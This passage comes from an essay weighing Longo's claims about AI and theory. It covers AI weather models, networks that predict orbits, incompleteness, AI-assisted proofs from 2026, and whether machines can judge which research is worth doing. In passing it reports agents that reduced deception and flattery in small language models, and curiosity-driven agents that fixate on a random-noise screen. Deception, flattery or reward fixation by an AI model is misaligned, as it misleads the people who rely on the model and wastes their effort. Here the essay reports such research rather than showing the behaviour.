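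Still, rounding seldom limits a forecast. A program that stores 0.1 as the fraction 1/10 will repeat the cycle correctly for as long as it runs. No thermometer is accurate to 17 significant figures, so even a physicist who could solve the continuous equations perfectly would have to start from measurements with errors much larger than those from rounding.

### Weather forecasts learned from data

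Weather is a good test of whether prediction from data can replace theory, because small errors grow quickly in the atmosphere too. Calude and Longo quote a 2012 paper by Fabio Cecconi and colleagues, who used weather forecasting as their example and wrote that for systems with even moderately many variables, "predictions based solely on observational data soon become problematic". Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, mention an older estimate that forecasting from data would need about 10³⁰ years of records.

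Google DeepMind's hurricane model has done far better with a few decades of data. According to an AFP report of November 2026, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as well.

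The old estimate was based on forecasters searching the records for a day like today, which is the recurrence method. Neural networks instead learn how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next, much as a program could learn the rule for the urns. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that the networks can also apply what they learn from an event in one region to a similar event in another.

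But these models don't learn from observations alone. Most of them train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with the output of a physics-based model. That model, which has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, fills in the places and times without measurements. DeepMind said in 2025 that it had trained its cyclone model on such a reconstruction and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. Anderson can't claim the result as a success for data without theory, because physicists' equations helped to produce the data.

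AI weather models may not have learned the physics behind the weather they predict. In physics-based simulations, a tiny disturbance grows very fast where there are thunderstorms and changes the whole pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. It then spreads, and after about two weeks it has affected even the largest weather systems. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that tiny disturbances did not show this rapid early growth in the AI model Pangu-Weather. When they started it with errors as large as those in real forecasts, it behaved much like a physics-based model. Someone who relied on Pangu-Weather would therefore wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

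Their 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran six AI models from starting points that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In some models, the differences again did not grow rapidly. In others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise and in some cases depended on which kind of processor ran the model.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the cause is that the training data leave out small, fast changes. They tested this on a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step showed something very like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

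Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. It has separate versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hour at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0, but small errors grew more realistically in the 1-hour version. The 1-hour version also has to run 24 times as often to cover the same period, so its own mistakes can build up over more steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small-scale weather without its fast-growing errors.

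Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, differences between the forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should. The three models that rely purely on learning didn't reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. The fourth, NeuralGCM, calculates large-scale winds from physical equations and did reproduce it. But small differences at a scale of about 400 kilometres failed to grow quickly in NeuralGCM. In the other three models, differences at that scale were already near their maximum size at the start, so this test doesn't show how tiny differences would grow in them.

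These results support Longo's distinction better than his examples of dice and rivers do. A model can predict where a hurricane will be on Friday without reproducing the butterfly effect. But a scientist who used some of the best forecasting models to find out how far ahead the weather is predictable could get the wrong answer.

### Orbits without gravity

It is hard to tell what a weather model has learned, because nobody has a short and complete theory of the weather to compare it with. Planetary orbits are simpler, and Kepler could predict where a planet would be from its elliptical orbit. Newton explained the ellipses by a force *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. His law also applies to falling apples and the tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested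 whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the planets' next positions. It predicted them almost perfectly, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. But when they trained it further to give the force on each planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

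They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a short formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The cosines came from the list of functions the researchers gave the program, so nobody should take such a formula for a theory inside the network. But with the same list, the program found Newton's law in all five samples when the answers came from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

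This comparison may seem unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. A network given only positions therefore can't infer the mass, which is needed to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the results were nearly the same.

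In a smaller test, the researchers gave three language models the path of a planet and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the other values were poor. The models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied. Today's models are much stronger.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that much of the trouble with the orbit network came from its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used simplified orbits and gave their network continuous coordinates. They also added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

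When the network was given 100 past positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity, but the force less well. The reverse was true when it was given only two. The two-position version was closer to the underlying physics but, as with the weather models, it predicted less accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise.

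So a general-purpose network can come to represent Newton's force, and the first experiment didn't prove otherwise. But Liu and colleagues limited the network's input to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. They also found the force because they knew to look for it, and they acknowledge that the network itself never outputs a law.

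## Can a machine invent mathematics and choose scientific questions?

Mathematics is a better test than physics of whether a machine can come up with an idea, because a computer can check the result and there are no measurements to dispute. It also matters most to Longo's argument, because he thinks people first confused thought with rule-following in the foundations of mathematics.

### Hilbert's plan and its limits

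Hilbert wanted to show that his axioms for geometry contained no contradictions. He translated geometry into arithmetic by treating points as pairs of numbers, so any contradiction in geometry would also appear in arithmetic. He then had to show that arithmetic contained no contradictions, and in 1900 he put this on his list of 23 open problems. Longo stresses that Hilbert wanted the proof to be one that a machine could in principle carry out.

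Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the plan could not succeed. He gave every formula a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about whole numbers. He then built a formula G that amounts to "G has no proof from these axioms". If the axioms proved G, G would be false. So if they prove only truths, G has no proof and is therefore true. Gödel also showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

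Turing found a related limit on programs in 1936. Suppose a program could tell whether any given program would ever stop on any given input. Someone could then write a second program that uses the first to check whether a program would stop when run on its own code, then runs forever if it would and stops if it wouldn't. Run on its own code, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. The first program therefore cannot exist, and Turing deduced that no program can decide which formulas of logic have proofs.

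Longo takes these results as limits on manipulating signs, not on thinking. But they don't give people an advantage over machines. A mathematician accepts G as true because she trusts the axioms, and a program can add G to its axioms too. Both then face a new unprovable formula. Turing showed only that no program can settle every question, and mathematicians have no method that does so either.

### Gauss's two rows

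Longo's distinction between inventing a proof and checking one is more promising. His example is the sum of the first *n* whole numbers. A computer can easily check the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 by induction, but someone has to have the formula first. The formula is right for *n* = 1. If it is right for some *n*, adding the next number gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + (*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, which is the same formula for *n* + 1.

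The young Gauss supposedly found the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* by writing them in a row and then again underneath in reverse. With five numbers, 1 2 3 4 5 stands above 5 4 3 2 1, and each column adds up to 6. The five columns total 30, which counts every number twice, so the sum is 15. In general, there are *n* columns of *n* + 1, so the sum is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Longo calls the reversed row "an audacious mirror symmetry" and compares it to joining stars into a lion. In *Theorems as Constructive Visions*, he calls order and symmetry "construction principles" and distinguishes them from the "proof principles" of formal logic.

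He then asks how computation could replace the construction of knowledge if it cannot invent even this formula. In fact it can, using an algorithm that Bill Gosper, an American programmer and mathematician, published in 1978. The algorithm handles any sum in which the ratio of each term to the previous one is a fraction of two polynomials. For this sum, it looks for an expression *T*(*k*) that rises by *k* when *k* increases by one. It works out that *T* must have the form *ak*² + *bk* + *c*. That expression rises by 2*ak* + *a* + *b*, which equals *k* for every *k* only if *a* = 1/2 and *b* = −1/2. So *T*(*k*) = *k*(*k* − 1)/2, and the sum is *T*(*n* + 1) − *T*(1) = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. If a sum has no formula of this kind, the algorithm proves that none exists.

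Longo could reply that Gosper invented the algorithm. This is a version of Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection that machines do only what people program them to do. Kureha (2023), in *Implications of Automating Science*, recalls Turing's answer that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. This applies to Gauss too, since someone taught him to add. Still, Gosper's algorithm searches a family of formulas that people had already described. It is enough to answer Longo's example, but it does not show that a machine can find an unfamiliar kind of idea.

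### True but unprovable

Gödel built his formula G to show that arithmetic is incomplete, and nobody had wanted to prove G before. Longo emphasizes concrete incompleteness more, which is the existence of meaningful statements about whole numbers that are true but can't be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic. His chapter doesn't name such a theorem, but Reuben Goodstein published one in 1944 that anyone can try out.

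The sequence starts from 3, which is 2 + 1 in powers of 2. The first step changes the 2 to a 3, which gives 3 + 1 = 4, and subtracts 1 to get 3. The second step writes this in powers of 3, changes the 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, which gives 3 again. The base is now 4, and the number 3 contains no 4 to change, so each later step only subtracts 1. The whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Exponents change along with the base, so a sequence that starts from 4, or 2², goes on to 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, then 60. It also reaches 0, but only after a number of steps that has about 121 million digits.

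Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. He replaced the base at each step with ω, an infinite number larger than every whole number. The sequence from 3 then becomes ω + 1, ω, 3, 2, 1, 0, which decreases at every step, even where the original stayed at 3. Such numbers, called ordinals, can't decrease forever. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Goodstein's theorem can't be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic, although it can be proved from them for any particular starting number.

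Longo's *Reflections on Concrete Incompleteness* (2011) gives two cases of his own. One is Harvey Friedman's version of a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Kruskal proved that in any infinite list of finite trees (branching diagrams), an earlier tree fits inside a later one. The other is Jean-Yves Girard's theorem that every program in a certain programming language eventually stops. Longo traces the proofs to people's sense of order and symmetry in space and time.

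In the chapter, Longo adds that for such theorems "even a posteriori proof-checking is badly defined". This is wrong. A theorem that the axioms of arithmetic cannot prove may have a proof in a stronger formal system, where a computer can check it line by line. Blanchette, Fleury and Traytel, in *Nested Multisets, Hereditary Multisets, and Syntactic Ordinals in Isabelle/HOL*, checked a proof of Goodstein's theorem this way using Isabelle, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a formal proof. They wrote ordinals as nested brackets, with {} for 0, {{}} for 1, and {{{}}} for ω, the infinite number on which the proof depends. The computer compares these expressions by rule.

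*Hydra Story* (Castéran, 2018) presents a machine proof of a related theorem by Kirby and Paris, in which Hercules always defeats a hydra that grows new heads. Longo's own cases also have machine-checked proofs. Thorsten Altenkirch published one for Girard's theorem in 1993, and in 2013 Christian Sternagel published one for Kruskal's theorem, from which Friedman's version follows.

Somebody had to accept the stronger axioms, since they don't follow from the axioms of arithmetic, but somebody had to accept the axioms of arithmetic too. Longo calls concrete incompleteness "much stronger" than Gödel's result, and it is closer to what mathematicians care about. Cheng (2024), in *Some Reflections on the Relationship Between Logical Incompleteness and Concrete Incompleteness*, also argues that the two differ in essential ways. Yet Gödel's result is harder to avoid, because it applies again whenever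 someone adds axioms, whereas Goodstein's theorem becomes provable once the axioms are strong enough.

### The proofs of 2026

Longo doesn't separate two claims about real proofs. The first is that any relevant proof requires inventing new mathematical structures. The second is that mathematicians rarely set out to prove a formula someone has already written down, and normally start from a question and find the formula on the way. He gives Fermat's last theorem as an exception to the second claim, but points out that Andrew Wiles still needed deep new ideas for his 1993 proof.

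AI systems tested the first claim in the autumn of 2026. The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859. It concerns the function ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s*. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the function is zero lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The positions of these points control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

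On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He had started from a simpler related problem, counting the points on a curve in a finite number system. Sergei Stepanov solved that problem in 1969 by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, so if each point counts *m* times, there are at most *d*/*m* points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives.

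Alpöge therefore needed a substitute for repeated zeros. He had noticed two useful ideas in a simplified version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting where they might combine. This led to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and to the idea of chaining them. Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

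*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains how the rest fits together. The chains and other tools from modern number theory limit how large certain sums over primes can get. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would break that limit, so there are none there. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

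Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines in Lean, another proof assistant. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checking programs had accepted it. The communities also confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had both versions checked, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that both passed.

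Mathematicians have checked much more of the proof than they understand. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems, but the second version, from 22 November, still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, judged it too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

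De Toffoli and Duede take a position close to Longo's in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think a proof should be something people can grasp and share, so that anyone could in principle work through it without trusting anybody else. The Lean proof is not yet like this. But it establishes that the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now study an argument they know is correct. Understanding it may take years, and AI may do part of the explaining, as it did for Rubinstein.

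OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture a month earlier. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus when averaged over time. OpenAI says in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

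The third result is the best evidence about invention because people did so little of the inventing. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point of a network, such as towns joined by cable. Computer scientists had wanted a method that makes no random choices and always finds such a tree in a number of steps proportional to the number of links. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they proved to be as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they didn't know how fast that was.

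Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method of the desired kind on 23 November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified what OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had produced. So people can analyse and improve an idea that came from a machine.

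These results refute Longo's first claim if he means that only people can invent what a hard proof needs. Terence Tao, whom Williams quotes, had said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Alpöge supplied part of that connection, so the credit there is shared. Much less of the invention in the spanning-tree result can be credited to a person.

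It also weakens the second claim. People asked the model to find a method, much as Longo asks his reader for the sum of the first *n* numbers, and did not give it a formula to prove. Even when the final statement is fixed, as in the Riemann proof, someone or something has to decide which intermediate statements to try. But people had posed all three problems and had agreed for decades that they mattered, so none of the proofs tests whether a machine can find a question that deserves this much effort.

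### Who chooses the question?

Machines have produced new statements for people to prove since the 1970s. Kureha mentions Douglas Lenat's 1977 program AM, which arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach had proposed it in 1742, but later programs have proposed formulas that nobody had seen before. A computer can generate millions of such statements. It is harder to tell which ones are worth studying, and Lenat had to write AM's rules for what counted as interesting.

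Kureha separates two things that people call autonomy. A robot that works without anyone controlling it is automatic, but philosophers reserve "autonomous" for something that sets its own goals. King's robot Adam was automatic. In work published in 2009, it looked for the yeast genes that encode enzymes biologists knew to exist but could not match to a gene. Adam proposed candidate genes, grew strains of yeast that lacked them and measured how adding particular nutrients changed the strains' growth. Musslick and colleagues call Adam the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. People had chosen the yeast and the missing genes to look for, and had written the model of yeast metabolism that Adam reasoned from.

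*Automating science* (2026) proposes that anyone who discusses automation should state where the machine's work ends and people's begins. This is also useful for newer systems such as Robin, a group of AI agents that searches for treatments, which the research organisation FutureHouse presented in 2025. Researchers asked Robin to find a treatment for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, which damages sight. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and proposed drugs to test. People ran the laboratory experiments and Robin analysed the results. It settled on ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that nobody had proposed for this disease. The drug has not yet been shown to work against the disease in patients.

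In August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents worked as researchers on AI safety, as Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents reduced ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small language models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents invented these methods, but people had picked the ten faults and could measure each one. People also chose the problem for Robin, which then chose how to approach it.

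Judging which research is worth doing seems harder for machines. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE*, also from August 2026, by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would do as well as that model about 4 per cent of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Astra had supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree method, so a model can evidently be good at solving problems without having this kind of judgement.

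Even so, the test measures agreement with experts, who are sometimes wrong about what will matter. A machine with better judgement would lose points for disagreeing with them. Longo should be especially wary of the test, since he thinks a new idea begins with someone who disagrees. A fairer test would let machines choose and carry out projects, then judge them by how other scientists received the results, which could take years.

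Programmers have tried to give machines something like curiosity. Krenn and Champion describe game-playing agents that earn a reward for actions whose consequences they can't predict. Such agents learn to play many video games without access to the score. But when researchers put a television showing random pictures into a virtual maze, an agent could stay in front of the screen instead of exploring, because the pictures were always unpredictable even though there was nothing to learn from them.

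People struggle to say what makes a research idea interesting. For the SciMuse project, more than a hundred research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society rated over 4,000 AI-generated ideas, but Krenn and Champion still can't explain what made some of them interesting. Musslick and colleagues add that scientists choose questions partly based on their peers' opinions, the news and funding announcements, which are hard to turn into a goal for a program. But people choose questions without an exact definition of interest, and a machine might learn to do the same from enough examples.

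AI may already be affecting which questions people choose. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered an approximately 5 per cent narrower range of topics and led to 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

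Successful scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused their success. The narrowing is also small. It does fit Longo's remark that "no tool is neutral", because AI works best where there are plenty of data, which gives scientists who want to use it a reason to work in those fields. Most of the papers date from before AI agents could propose a project, so the scientists narrowed the range themselves.
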